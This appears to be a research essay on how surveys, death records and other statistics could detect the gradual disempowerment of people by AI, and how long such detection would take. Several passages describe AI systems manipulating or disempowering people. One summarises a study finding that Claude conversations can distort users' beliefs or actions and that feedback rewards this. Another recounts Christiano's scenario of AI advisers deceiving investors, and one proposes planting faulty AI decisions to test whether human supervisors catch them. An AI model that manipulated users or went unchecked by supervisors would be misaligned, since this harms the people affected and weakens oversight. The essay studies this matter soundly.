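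The gradual disempowerment argument ties people's influence to being needed, so the change that would matter most to it is people relying on AI instead of one another. Someone who used to ask a colleague for help and now asks a chatbot may still think as well of colleagues as before. In a small example of contact and trust moving separately, Pew found that the share of Americans who know most or all of their neighbours fell from three in ten in 2018 to about a quarter in 2025, while generalized trust stayed level.

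### Why the total moves slowly

Part of the long American decline in trust came from generational replacement rather than from individuals becoming less trusting. Older, more trusting generations died, and less trusting ones took their place. In General Social Survey data up to the mid-1990s, Glaeser and colleagues found that 42% of people born in 1911–1915 were trusting, compared with 30% of those born in 1961–1965. *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century* (Marsden, Smith and Hout, 2020) concludes that most of the changes the survey has recorded have been gradual and that replacement contributed to many of them.

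The decline in trust is roughly the size that generational replacement would produce. If 2% of adults die each year and the young people who replace them are 18 points less trusting, as in Pew's comparison of the under-30s with the over-65s, the national figure falls by 0.36 points a year. The decline up to 2018 was 0.26 points a year. Some of the gap may come from age itself, in which case the young will become more trusting as they get older.

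A new cause that works through upbringing would take decades to show. Suppose AI makes everyone who turns 18 from 2026 onwards ten points less trusting than they would have been, and has no effect on older people. The national figure would fall by an extra 0.2 points a year. Even if trust were otherwise stable, the General Social Survey would need until 2052, or 14 surveys, to detect a decline that slow. In practice, detection would be harder because the analyst would have to separate this decline from the one that earlier generations had already started.

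Surveying young adults directly would reveal the decline much sooner. Two polls as large as Pew's, each with perhaps 5,000 people under 30, could detect a fall of about four points in that group, allowing for the design effect implied by Pew's margin of error. In this example, trust among people under 30 would fall that much in about five years.

Adults can also change their minds, so a cause that affects everyone at once could change overall trust before a new generation grows up. Pew asked the same 4,451 people in 2020 and 2025. A quarter changed their answer, but 14% gained trust and 11% lost it, so the overall level of trust hardly changed. People who were not living comfortably were more likely to lose trust, and other research links lower trust to losing a job. If AI put many people out of work, trust could fall within a few years.

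### Questions worth adding

NORC should keep the standard question exactly as it is, because changing it would make new answers hard to compare with the long record of earlier ones. The additions below would cover what the question doesn't measure.

| Question to add | What a change in the answers could reveal |
|---|---|
| The standard question on a scale from 0 to 10, in every survey | Growing distrust among people who are already distrustful |
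| Trust in a total stranger met in person | Wariness of strangers, with fewer answers about friends |
| Trust in a stranger met only online | Suspicion that is limited to online contact |
| Whether a photo or document from an unknown sender is probably genuine | Loss of confidence in evidence |
| Whether people last went to a person or an AI system for advice, help or company | AI replacing other people |
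| Whether a stranger would return a lost wallet, alongside real wallet experiments | Suspicion that people's behaviour does not justify |

Robbins (2022), in *Measuring Generalized Trust*, developed questions about imaginary strangers that cover four kinds of trust. In the version Landesvatter and Bauer used, respondents say whether they would trust a stranger to keep a damaging secret, repay a $1,000 loan, give advice about money or look after a child. The question about money advice could easily be asked about an AI system instead of a stranger. Algan (2018) recommends that national statistical offices ask about trust regularly and also run experiments on representative samples, which would avoid relying on Harvard students or hotel receptionists.

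If there is room for only two new questions, the ones about strangers met in person and strangers met online are the most useful pair. A change in survey mode or in who responds would probably affect both answers similarly, so the gap between them should be more reliable than either answer alone. It is too late to change the 2026 General Social Survey, so new questions could give a first reading in 2028 and a first measure of change in 2030.

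## Health statistics and the delay before a decline is recognized

Death records can reveal changes that a survey of 1,000 people would miss, but only if someone looks at the right group. In the United States, the death rate of middle-aged white people stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1990s, but researchers largely overlooked this until November 2015.

### Rising deaths in midlife

Case and Deaton (2015), in *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans*, compared death rates at ages 45 to 54 in the United States and six other rich countries. From 1978 to 1998, the rate among white Americans fell by about 2% a year, matching the average in the other six. After 1998, the other countries' rates kept falling at that pace, but the rate among white non-Hispanic Americans rose by about 0.5% a year. It was 381.5 deaths per 100,000 people in 1999 and 415.4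 in 2013. Over the same years, the rates for Black and Hispanic Americans of that age fell.

Suicide, drug or alcohol poisoning, and chronic liver disease account for most of the rise. Case and Deaton later called these "deaths of despair." If the white death rate had stayed at its 1998 level, 96,000 fewer people would have died in midlife by 2013, and 488,500 fewer if it had kept falling as before.

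Analysts could have detected this in the records much earlier. If the group had 28 million members in 1999 (an assumed figure), about 107,000 of them died that year, and chance would typically move that number by 0.3%. Bad flu seasons and other temporary causes add further variation from year to year, assumed here to be 1%. Mortality went from falling 2% a year to rising 0.5% a year. With ten years of earlier data for comparison, two years of data after the change would have been enough to detect it with 80% power, or four years if the added variation was 2%. With 1% variation, an analyst testing 100 groups at once with the Bonferroni correction would also have needed four years.

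If final data took two years to appear (also an assumption), the published figures were enough to detect the change by the end of 2002, or 2004 with the higher noise. Case and Deaton's paper came 11 to 13 years later. An analyst would also have had to find the turning point, which this calculation fixes at 1998, but that would not have taken a decade.

### Why it took so long

The CDC's regular reports did not show the rise. Case and Deaton suggest this may be because it appears only in figures broken down by both age and ethnic group. The 7,000 extra deaths in 2013 were just 0.3% or so of the roughly 2.6 million US deaths that year, and death rates among people aged 65 to 74 were still falling by 2% a year.

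CDC reports had highlighted a narrowing gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans, which looked like progress. But at ages 45 to 54, the gap in death rates narrowed mostly because white people were doing worse. The ratio of the Black death rate to the white non-Hispanic rate fell from 2.09 in 1999 to 1.40 in 2013. If the white rate had kept falling, the ratio in 2013 would still have been 1.97.

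Officials also recorded the deaths under separate causes. They classify an overdose as an accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined, and count liver disease separately. Researchers had already reported that suicides and poisonings were rising in midlife, but they had missed that the increases were large enough to raise the total death rate.

In many groups, a fall in deaths from other causes, such as heart disease, hid the rise. The table below splits the change in the death rates reported by Case and Deaton into two parts.

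| White non-Hispanics aged 45–54 | Suicide, poisoning and liver disease | All other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +37.0 | −3.1 | +33.9 |
| High school or less | +73.5 | +60.9 | +134.4 |
| Some college, no bachelor's degree | +23.7 | −27.0 | −3.3 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +7.2 | −64.2 | −57.0 |

*Change in deaths per 100,000 people, 1999 to 2013.*

The total alone showed a slight improvement for people with some college education. Deaths from the three causes also rose in every five-year age group from 30–34 to 60–64, but they were numerous enough to reverse the overall trend only in midlife.

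Government health surveys also showed signs of decline. Between 1997–1999 and 2011–2013, the share of white non-Hispanics aged 45 to 54 who said they were unable to work roughly doubled, to 9.2%. On average, people in this group reported one more day of poor mental health a month. These changes had received little comment either.

### What survived the criticism

A month after the paper appeared, Gelman and Auerbach pointed out in *Age-aggregation bias in mortality trends* (2015) that the group had grown older. Its average age rose from 49.3 to 49.7 years as the baby boomers passed through it. If the death rate rises by 10% with each year of age (an assumed figure), those 0.4 years would raise the group's rate by about 4%, nearly half of the 8.9% increase.

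Gelman and Auerbach calculated that ageing accounts for about half of the rise since 1999 and all of the rise since 2005. The age-adjusted death rate rose until 2005 and then levelled off. By 2013, men's rate had fallen almost to its 1999 level, but women's was still higher than in 1999.

According to *age adjustment mortality update* (2015), Deaton replied that death rates had risen at every age from 47 to 52. The update puts the average age-adjusted increase at about 4%, so the rise was real but about half as large as it first appeared.

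The comparison with other countries is much sounder, as Gelman and Auerbach accept. A death rate that falls by 2% a year drops by about a quarter in 14 years, so white Americans would have fallen far behind those countries even if their own rate had stayed level.

Whether despair caused the deaths is less certain. Ruhm (2018), in *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?*, argues that the overdose epidemic mainly reflects the availability and cost of drugs. He compared 3,098 counties from 1999 to 2015. Drug deaths were higher in counties whose economies declined more, but economic conditions explained only about a tenth of the increase, according to Equitable Growth's *The opioid crisis*. Case and Deaton (2018), in *Deaths of despair redux*, replied that they had already tested and rejected the economic explanation that Ruhm attributed to them.

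The original research on deaths of despair hardly measured despair. *Unpacking Psychological Vulnerabilities in Deaths of Despair* notes that researchers inferred it from the causes of death. It also describes a long-running study of Americans in midlife, which found that life satisfaction fell substantially among people of low socioeconomic status between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s. This is consistent with despair causing the deaths, but the same conditions could separately make people less satisfied and lead them to take dangerous drugs.

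Case and Deaton's comparison of white, Black and Hispanic Americans also left out Native Americans, who had the worst increase in midlife mortality, 34% since 2000, according to *The U.S. Health Care System on the Eve of the Covid-19 Epidemic*. *The U-Shaped Curve of Health Inequalities Over the 20th and 21st Centuries* reports that death rates have also risen since 2010 among Black and Hispanic people without a degree.

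### The fall since 2021

*Pain in the Nation 2026* (Trust for America's Health, 2026) reports that the combined death rate from alcohol, drugs and suicide peaked in 2021, then fell by 4% in 2023 and 16% in 2024. In 2024, 79,384 Americans died of overdoses, 46,714 of alcohol-induced causes and 48,824 by suicide. These figures overlap because some overdoses are suicides. Ahmad and colleagues' provisional count for 2025 is 48,789 suicides, almost unchanged from 2024.

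Overdose deaths have fallen the most. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that they peaked at 112,418 in the 12 months to August 2023 and fell to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026. Dasgupta's group was writing about the decline in 2024, about a year after the peak. Researchers noticed this turn more than ten times as fast as they had noticed the rise in midlife deaths, because they were watching monthly figures for a cause of death they already cared about.

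The pattern of the fall partly supports Ruhm. In 2024 the death rate from overdoses fell by 26%, but the rates from alcohol and suicide fell by only 4% and 3%. If less despair were the main reason, the three rates should have fallen more evenly. Dasgupta considers changes in drug supply, behaviour, prevention and treatment, and cautions against any single explanation.

Deaths of despair fell, but the share of Americans whom Gallup classes as thriving fell over the same years. An analyst who used those deaths to measure wellbeing would have concluded that the country was recovering.

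National figures can also hide local increases. Jennings (2026) found in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* that overdose deaths fell by 12% nationally in the year to March 2026 but rose in 430 counties. Jennings could not determine the trend for nearly half of all counties because the CDC withholds any count from one to nine. A full count of deaths is therefore of limited use to outsiders studying a small place or group.

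### From interview or death to publication

The reporting lag is the time between a change in the population and the publication of data that could show it. The table gives the delay to publication from both the end and the midpoint of the period covered. The delay from the midpoint is roughly how long before publication the average interview or death took place.

| Data | Period covered | Published | Months from end | Months from midpoint |
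|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC overdose estimates | 12 months | Monthly | 4 | 10 |
| US deaths, provisional | 2025 | July 2026 | 6 | 12 |
| US deaths, final | 2024 | January 2026 | 13 | 19 |
| US life tables | 2024 | August 2026 | 20 | 26 |
| Gallup World Poll, in the World Happiness Report | 2023–2025 | March 2026 | 2 | 20 |
| General Social Survey | April–November 2026 | Late spring 2027 (expected) | 6 | 10 |
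| Healthy life expectancy, in the World Happiness Report | 2021 | March 2026 | 50 | 56 |

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) was published with the detailed figures nearly seven months after the CDC announced the record life expectancy for 2024. Some surveys are published faster than anything in the table. Gallup has often published its American life evaluations in the same year it conducted the interviews, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes the unemployment rate about three weeks after the week it describes.

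The oldest data, in the last row, are for healthy life expectancy, an estimate of how many years people live in good health. It is one of six variables that Helliwell and colleagues use to explain differences in happiness between countries. The World Health Organization's figures ended in 2021, so Helliwell and colleagues extrapolated them to 2025, and they also used forecasts for economic output in 2025. Neither affects the rankings, but an extrapolation continues the old trend and cannot reveal a new decline. In their model, a loss of two years of healthy life would lower a country's expected ladder score by 0.07 points. If such a loss had happened since 2021, the model would have attributed any resulting fall in happiness to something else.

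Provisional death counts are much more recent but tend to be too low. An overdose may need a long investigation, including toxicology tests, before officials can record the cause. CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts* reports that provisional figures for late 2015 were about 5% below the final ones in places where fewer than 1% of death records were awaiting investigation. Elsewhere, provisional counts can be up to 30% too low. The CDC corrects for the usual delay, for example by multiplying a count that is normally 90% complete by 1.1. If investigators in a state become slower than usual, the correction will be too small and deaths may seem to fall. Faster reporting allowed the CDC to shorten its waiting period from six months to four in February 2022.

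The CDC publishes overdose deaths as 12-month totals, which removes seasonal swings but makes a change take even longer to show. If monthly deaths suddenly rose by 20% and stayed there, the 12-month total would be only 5% higher after three months, and the CDC would publish that figure four months later.

### Cuts to official statistics

In 2025 and 2026 the federal mental health and addiction agency, SAMHSA, lost about half its workforce, and the CDC's injury centre reportedly lost more than 200 people. Trust for America's Health says these staff tracked new trends in behavioural health and helped states respond to them. The cuts therefore leave fewer people who might notice an unusual pattern, even if deaths are still counted.

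Publication of US death counts has shown little sign of slowing so far. The provisional report for 2025 appeared in July 2026. *NCHS Provisional Report on U.S. Mortality for 2024* (Tsai, 2025) announced the provisional report for 2024 in September 2025, two months later in the year. But the final figures for 2024 took 13 months, compared with the usual 11.

Other official statistics have been interrupted or ended. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 stopped the Current Population Survey's October interviews, so there is no official US unemployment rate for that month. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its yearly report on how many households struggle to afford food.

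In a short series, a missing survey makes a decline hardest to detect when it is the last one. With the noise assumed earlier for the trust question, the smallest decline that the six General Social Surveys in a decade could detect is 0.86 percentage points a year. If NORC had to cancel the last survey, that minimum would rise to about 1.3 points a year. Cancelling one of the two middle surveys would raise it only to about 0.97.

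### Adding up the delays

Suppose a country's average ladder score starts to fall by 0.05 points a year, and Gallup's 2027 survey is the first to record the decline. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, detecting it would take 11 yearly surveys. If the analyst also had 20 surveys from before the decline, and the average had been flat throughout them, seven would be enough.

Publication adds only a few months to either figure, but recognition may take much longer. If the decline in young people's life evaluations began in 2012, it became prominent in the World Happiness Report about four years after Gallup's published data could have revealed it. For midlife deaths, the delay was about 12 years.

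| Step | Surveys during the decline only | With 20 flat surveys before it |
|---|---|---|
| First survey in the decline | 2027 | 2027 |
| Last survey needed | 2037 | 2033 |
| Publication | March 2038 | March 2034 |
| Recognition after a further 4 years | 2042 | 2038 |
| Recognition after a further 12 years | 2050 | 2046 |

*Assumed: a fall of 0.05 ladder points a year, total noise of 0.130 points with autocorrelation of 0.3, and 80% power.*

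The delay in recognition is the easiest to shorten. Without any new interviews, a team that tested a fixed list of groups and causes of death each time new data appeared might recognize a decline a decade sooner. The team would still have to persuade others that the decline was real, as Case and Deaton had to.

AI has spread quickly compared with these delays. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years later. In that time, NORC completed one new General Social Survey, in 2024. The World Happiness Report published in March 2026 was the first whose three-year average came entirely from interviews after ChatGPT's release, and its healthy-life-expectancy data still ended before the release. If the slow phase lasted only about a year, as Christiano suggested it might, it could be over before results from any annual survey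 covering it were published.

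## Whether people would report a loss of control

Faster publication would help only if people's answers changed as they lost influence. Life evaluations and trust are at best indirect signs of that loss. A few surveys ask more directly whether people feel free, in control of their lives or able to affect what their government does.

### Questions about freedom and control

In the World Poll, Gallup asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. According to Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026), the median share of people satisfied across countries rose from 71% in 2006 to 82% in 2025. Of the 108 countries surveyed in both years, satisfaction rose by at least ten points in 54 and fell by at least ten points in only eight. The largest gains were in Kosovo and its neighbours. Four of the eight countries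 with large declines are rich democracies: the United States (down 16 points), France (15), the United Kingdom (13) and Canada (10).

The World Values Survey, an academic survey that began in 1981, comes closer to measuring influence. It contrasts people who feel they have completely free choice with people who feel that "what they do has no real effect on what happens to them", then asks respondents to rate their own choice and control from 1 to 10. The answer counts in IHSN's *How much freedom of choice and control over own life (V55)*, a catalogue entry for the survey's sixth wave, give an average of 7.1 and a standard deviation of about 2.25. With 1,000 interviews per wave and a design effect of 1.4, the minimum detectable effect in one country is about 0.33 points, the same as for the ladder.

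The World Values Survey is infrequent. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, according to King's College London's *UK satisfaction with politics internationally low*, so it might measure each country only once or twice during a slow ten-year decline. A country's average sense of control could also fall because its population is ageing, even if no one has lost any control. Chopik, Confer and Motyl found in *Age differences in free will and control perceptions across the lifespan* that older people feel less control over their lives.

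The longest record concerns government. The American National Election Studies, a series of surveys that began in 1948, ask Americans whether people like them have a say in what the government does and whether public officials care what they think. Political scientists call this belief external efficacy. On a scale from 0 to 100, Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, found averages of 67.8 in 1952, 46.8 in 2000 and 22.1 in 2024. Two surveys as precise as the one in 2024 could detect a fall of about 1.5 points if sampling error were the only source of error. However, the average has fallen by about a point a year since 2000 and at that pace would reach zero in just over 20 years, which leaves little room for a new decline to show.

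### Stable lives in a failing country

Druckman and colleagues compared these opinions about the country with Americans' reports about themselves. On average, people placed their family's income at exactly the same point on a five-point scale in 1972 and 2024. Health and happiness changed little over most of that period, but satisfaction with democracy fell, as did confidence in banks, Congress, schools, medicine and the press. The surveys now include web interviews, but face-to-face interviews alone show the same general trends.

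Druckman and colleagues call the recent declines in personal wellbeing minor. That is debatable, since one of them is essentially the fall in happiness that Peltzman calls a crash. *US happiness wellbeing trends* (2026) looks at several surveys and concludes that American happiness is near its lowest recorded level. In Gallup's *Satisfaction With Personal Life*, the share of people who were satisfied fell from 90% in January 2020 to 78% in January 2026, but it was also 78% in 2011 and 77% in January 1992. "Fairly stable" reasonably describes the past 50 years, though not the years since 2018.

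The contrast still matters for choosing which survey questions to track. If people who lose influence become gloomier about their country long before they become gloomier about their own lives, the ladder will be slow to show the loss, because it measures only how people rate their own lives.

### Feeling free and having influence

Gallup's freedom question measures satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with very little freedom. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, has recorded a worldwide decline in freedom over the same two decades in which Gallup recorded a rise in satisfaction. The two measures are only loosely related. In Greece, which Freedom House rates highly, 48% of people are satisfied with their freedom. In Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which it rates very low, more than 90% are.

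Two of those countries, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, have relied heavily on oil. In their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, as an existing example of states that depend less on their citizens. If people can stay content after their government stops needing them, we would expect high satisfaction in these two countries. But Gallup warns that people in restrictive countries may feel pressure to say they are satisfied, and it finds that satisfaction with freedom is also associated with comfortable household finances.

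External efficacy can also mislead in the other direction, by falling further than people's actual influence. In 1952 most Black Americans in the South could not vote, and Congress did not pass the Voting Rights Act until 1965. Yet efficacy in the country as a whole is now a third of its 1952 level. Other changes, such as the cost of election campaigns, may have reduced ordinary people's influence, but it is hard to believe they reduced it by two-thirds.

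Answers also depend on who won the last election. Gallup's *Land of the Free?* (2025) reports that 90% of American men who approved of President Trump in 2020 were satisfied with their freedom. In 2021, under President Biden, 77% of men who disapproved of him were satisfied. Many men were probably in both groups. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government quality of life* finds that gains in optimism in one party have historically offset losses in the other. If AI systems gradually took over the work of government while the parties continued to alternate in office, answers could keep following election results even as the winners controlled less and less.

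### How a score can replace a good life

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano contrasts improving someone's reported life satisfaction with helping that person live a good life. A government that tried thousands of small policy changes and kept whatever raised the score would keep some that improved people's lives and some that improved only their answers, even if nobody intended to deceive. Asking Americans about politics just before the ladder question shifted their answers by 0.6 points, which shows how easily answers can change.

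A question about control could fail in the same way. Christiano imagines investors who try to use their profits to change the world, surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Those investors would honestly rate their control over their lives highly. He also expects that legislation may come to be optimized to look as if it helps constituents. If so, people might become more likely to say that officials care what they think.

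The ladder can also fail to show a loss of influence even when nobody is trying to raise the score. Suppose a person's rating rises by 0.5 points for each point of comfort gained and falls by 0.1 for each point of influence lost, with both measured from 0 to 10. These weights are assumptions. If everyone lost four points of influence over a decade and gained one point of comfort, the average rating would rise by 0.1. Without the gain in comfort, it would fall by 0.04 points a year. Ten yearly surveys could only just detect that decline if the year-level noise were 0.10.

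A study by Paolo Verme in the World Database of Happiness, covering 267,870 people in 74 countries, found that those who felt more free and in control were also more satisfied with life. So people's ratings of their lives on the Cantril ladder should fall if they feel that they have lost control. It is harder to tell whether people who were losing control would feel it.

### When people notice

People can feel in control of things they do not affect. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold office workers lottery tickets for a dollar each. She let some choose their ticket and handed one to the others. When she asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted more than four times as much on average, although choosing could not improve their chances. A person who picks between options that an AI system has written might also feel in control of the result.

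People do notice some losses, though. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. A draft of the decision leaked on 2 May, while Gallup was interviewing. Before the leak, 80% of American women were satisfied with their freedom. Among women interviewed between the leak and 1 September, 68% were satisfied, while men's satisfaction barely changed. Assuming Gallup interviewed 100 women before the leak and 400 afterwards, with a design effect of 1.4, the fall would be barely statistically significant. But women's satisfaction was still only 69% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

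Life satisfaction may recover faster than that. PsyPost's *The psychological divide between Democrats and Republicans during democratic backsliding* describes a study in which Democrats became less happy and less satisfied with life in the first few weeks, then recovered before the study ended. The researchers suggest that people adapt to political stress. The two studies cover different people and events, so they are weak evidence that the freedom question resists adaptation better than the life-satisfaction question. Testing both questions on the same sample would be worthwhile.

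Research on legal rights is similarly mixed. *Does legal freedom satisfy?* reviews early work that linked civil rights to higher life satisfaction and later work that found no clear link. In one study, the link stopped being significant once the analysis included income, so surveys could miss disempowerment if incomes rose at the same time. In another study, on COVID-19 restrictions, life satisfaction fell more among people who placed a higher value on their freedoms.

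The abortion ruling was sudden, had a name and affected what women could do. Gradual disempowerment might have none of these features. External efficacy shows that people can report a slow loss of influence. But it also fell while millions of people gained the vote, so a further fall would not be enough to show that people had really lost influence.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

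*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of how people rate exchanges with AI that may weaken their own judgment. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under the study's definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a complete message for the user to send to an ex.

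The researchers used AI models to assess the conversations instead of reading them themselves. One model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from none to severe. Anthropic published the approximate rates.

| Disempowerment potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
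| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates of severe cases are uncertain because such cases are rare. In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have rated many moderate cases as severe. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the cases of distorted beliefs it rated as severe. On the other hand, the rates could be too low because the initial filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

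Potential disempowerment of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Users usually asked for the guidance they received, such as whether they were wrong or what to say next, and seldom pushed back against it.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them gave above-average ratings.

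People in this study recognized bad outcomes they could see but mostly failed to recognize distorted beliefs. In a survey, people could report regretting an AI system's advice, but they could not report false beliefs they don't recognize. The ratings are also limited because users chose whether to give them, and those who regretted a message may never have returned to the conversation.

These ratings are also a small example of the problem Christiano describes, because AI companies use human feedback in training. An assistant trained only to earn thumbs up would have some incentive to disempower its users. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change the share that were disempowering.

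Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics does not fully explain the increase. But different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

Harm on this scale would be hard to detect in national surveys. Suppose every adult had 100 conversations a year, each with the same 0.076% chance of severely distorting their beliefs. About 7% of adults would have at least one such conversation a year. If each of them lost half a point on the ladder, the national average would fall by less than 0.04 points. In practice, some people probably have many of these conversations, so fewer adults would be affected.

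Even a rate of zero would not rule out gradual disempowerment. Someone can see the world accurately, know what they value and act on it, and still have no effect on an economy or a state that no longer needs them. Sharma and colleagues make this distinction, and describe the loss that Kulveit and colleagues predict as more permanent and structural.

### Measuring influence directly

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence itself. The table lists some of their measures and, for each one, a harmless change that could produce the same reading.

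| Proposed measure | Loss that a rise could reveal | Harmless change that could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | The economy no longer needs human work | People own the AI and decide what it produces |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers no longer decide | Managers set the aims and can reverse any decision |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Money moves without human consent | AI places routine orders within a budget that people set |
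| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | People no longer shape their culture | Artists use AI to carry out their own ideas |
| Complexity of legislation | Citizens can't understand the law | AI tools make complicated laws easy to follow |

AI's share of GDP depends heavily on the accounting, even though it sounds like the most objective measure. Suppose a law firm earns $1 million a year and pays five lawyers $120,000 each, so 60% of its income goes to labour, about the long-run share for the US economy. It then replaces three of them with an AI service that costs $40,000 a year and does the same work. Labour's share drops to 24%. AI's share is 4% if statisticians count what the firm pays for it, or 60% if they count the share of the lawyers' work that it does. Most of the money that used to go to the three lawyers is now profit, so counting only AI spending would make the change look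 trivial.

The essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects more broadly that many of these measures do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Programmers who have AI write all their code may be able to build more of what they want. A comment under the essay gives the example of a piano, which lets a composer write music that would be impossible with the voice alone. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that sailors who forget how to navigate by the stars lose a skill but can still get where they want to go, as long as they have GPS. Kulveit and colleagues accept that telling the two kinds of use apart is an unsolved research problem.

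The objection holds for measures of use, but some tests come closer to measuring control. The essay suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do, and interviewing people who use AI in a particular job. It also suggests sending human supervisors faulty AI decisions that they should reject, to see whether they approve whatever they receive. This last test is useful because a low rejection rate in ordinary work could mean either that the AI makes few mistakes or that nobody is checking.

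Such a test would not need a large sample. If a company's supervisors caught 80% of planted errors one year and 50% a few years later, using 50 independent errors each time would give about a 90% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with the same probability would require about 390 each time. Another comment under the essay points out that supervisors may spot an error but do nothing because they fear legal liability, or may respond too slowly. The test should therefore also record whether the organization reversed the decision and how long that took.

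## Separating the effect of AI from other causes

Since 2022 people have lived through inflation, wars and the aftermath of a pandemic as well as the spread of chatbots. If their life evaluations fall, any of these could be the cause. To attribute the fall to AI, an analyst has to estimate how people would have rated their lives without AI, usually by comparing them with people whom AI has affected less.

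### Comparing groups before and after

AI has probably changed translators' work more than roofers'. If translators' average life evaluation falls by 0.4 points and roofers' by 0.1, the difference of 0.3 is an estimate of AI's effect on translators. This method, called difference-in-differences, can also compare regions or firms.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Suppose office workers' scores were already falling by 0.03 points a year relative to everyone else's, for reasons unrelated to AI. After five years, the comparison would show a false AI effect of 0.15 points. Analysts check earlier data for such trends, but one this small is as hard to detect before AI arrives as afterwards.

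Many studies also infer exposure from a job's tasks without measuring who uses AI, which understates any effect on users. If 50% of workers in the "exposed" jobs use AI and 20% of the others do, a loss of 0.3 points among users appears as a difference of only 0.09 points between the two groups.

Comparing two changes also takes more interviews than measuring one. The earlier before-and-after comparison needed 1,000 interviews in each of two years, or 2,000 in all, to detect a fall of 0.33 points. Difference-in-differences uses four averages, one for each group in each year. With n interviews behind each average, the standard error is

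SD × √(4 × design effect ÷ n)

With the same SD of 2.2 and design effect of 1.4, this standard error equals the earlier 0.116 when n is 2,000. Detecting a difference of the same size therefore requires 8,000 interviews in total, four times as many as before. With 2,000 interviews in total, the smallest detectable difference is 0.65 points.

How much this matters depends on who is harmed. Take a national fall of 0.33 points when half of all adults are highly exposed:

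| Who loses | Difference between the groups | Interviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the exposed half | 0.66 | About 2,000 |
| The other half too, but half as much | 0.22 | About 18,000 |
| Everyone equally | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, AI has harmed everyone and the method gives an estimate of zero. Fear of AI may already be close to this case. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work. If that worry lowers life evaluations, it also lowers them in the comparison group. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to isolate, because roofers would lose influence along with everyone else.

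### Studies of workers

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) used survey data from 2000 to 2020 to compare German workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health, but it did find small negative effects on job and life satisfaction when it used workers' own reports of exposure. Their earlier working paper, which IZA featured in 2023, had reported lower satisfaction among exposed workers, so the result seems to depend on how the analysis is done.

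A study like this could easily miss a modest effect. Suppose it covers 100 occupations, half of them highly exposed to AI, with 50 workers in each. Suppose also that life satisfaction has an SD of 1.7, a person's answers in the two periods correlate at 0.5, and each occupation's average swings by 0.10 points for reasons unrelated to AI. Under these assumptions, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.15 points. The German data also end two years before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show any effect of chatbots.

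Official records allow much more precise comparisons. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot adoption to Danish employment records. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects on earnings and recorded hours larger than 2%. Deaton's figures from the Great Recession imply that a 2% loss of income would lower ladder scores by less than 0.01 points. So chatbots had probably not harmed Danish workers' wellbeing by lowering their pay, but the records don't cover loneliness or loss of control.

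In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) used a 2023 survey that asked 5,742 Finnish employees directly about their wellbeing. They found no systematic link between AI use and job satisfaction, though employees who used AI were more engaged in their work. Only 585 respondents used AI themselves, and 99 said without reservation that it was essential to their work. Comparing those 99 with people whose workplaces had no AI could miss a difference of nearly 0.3 standard deviations.

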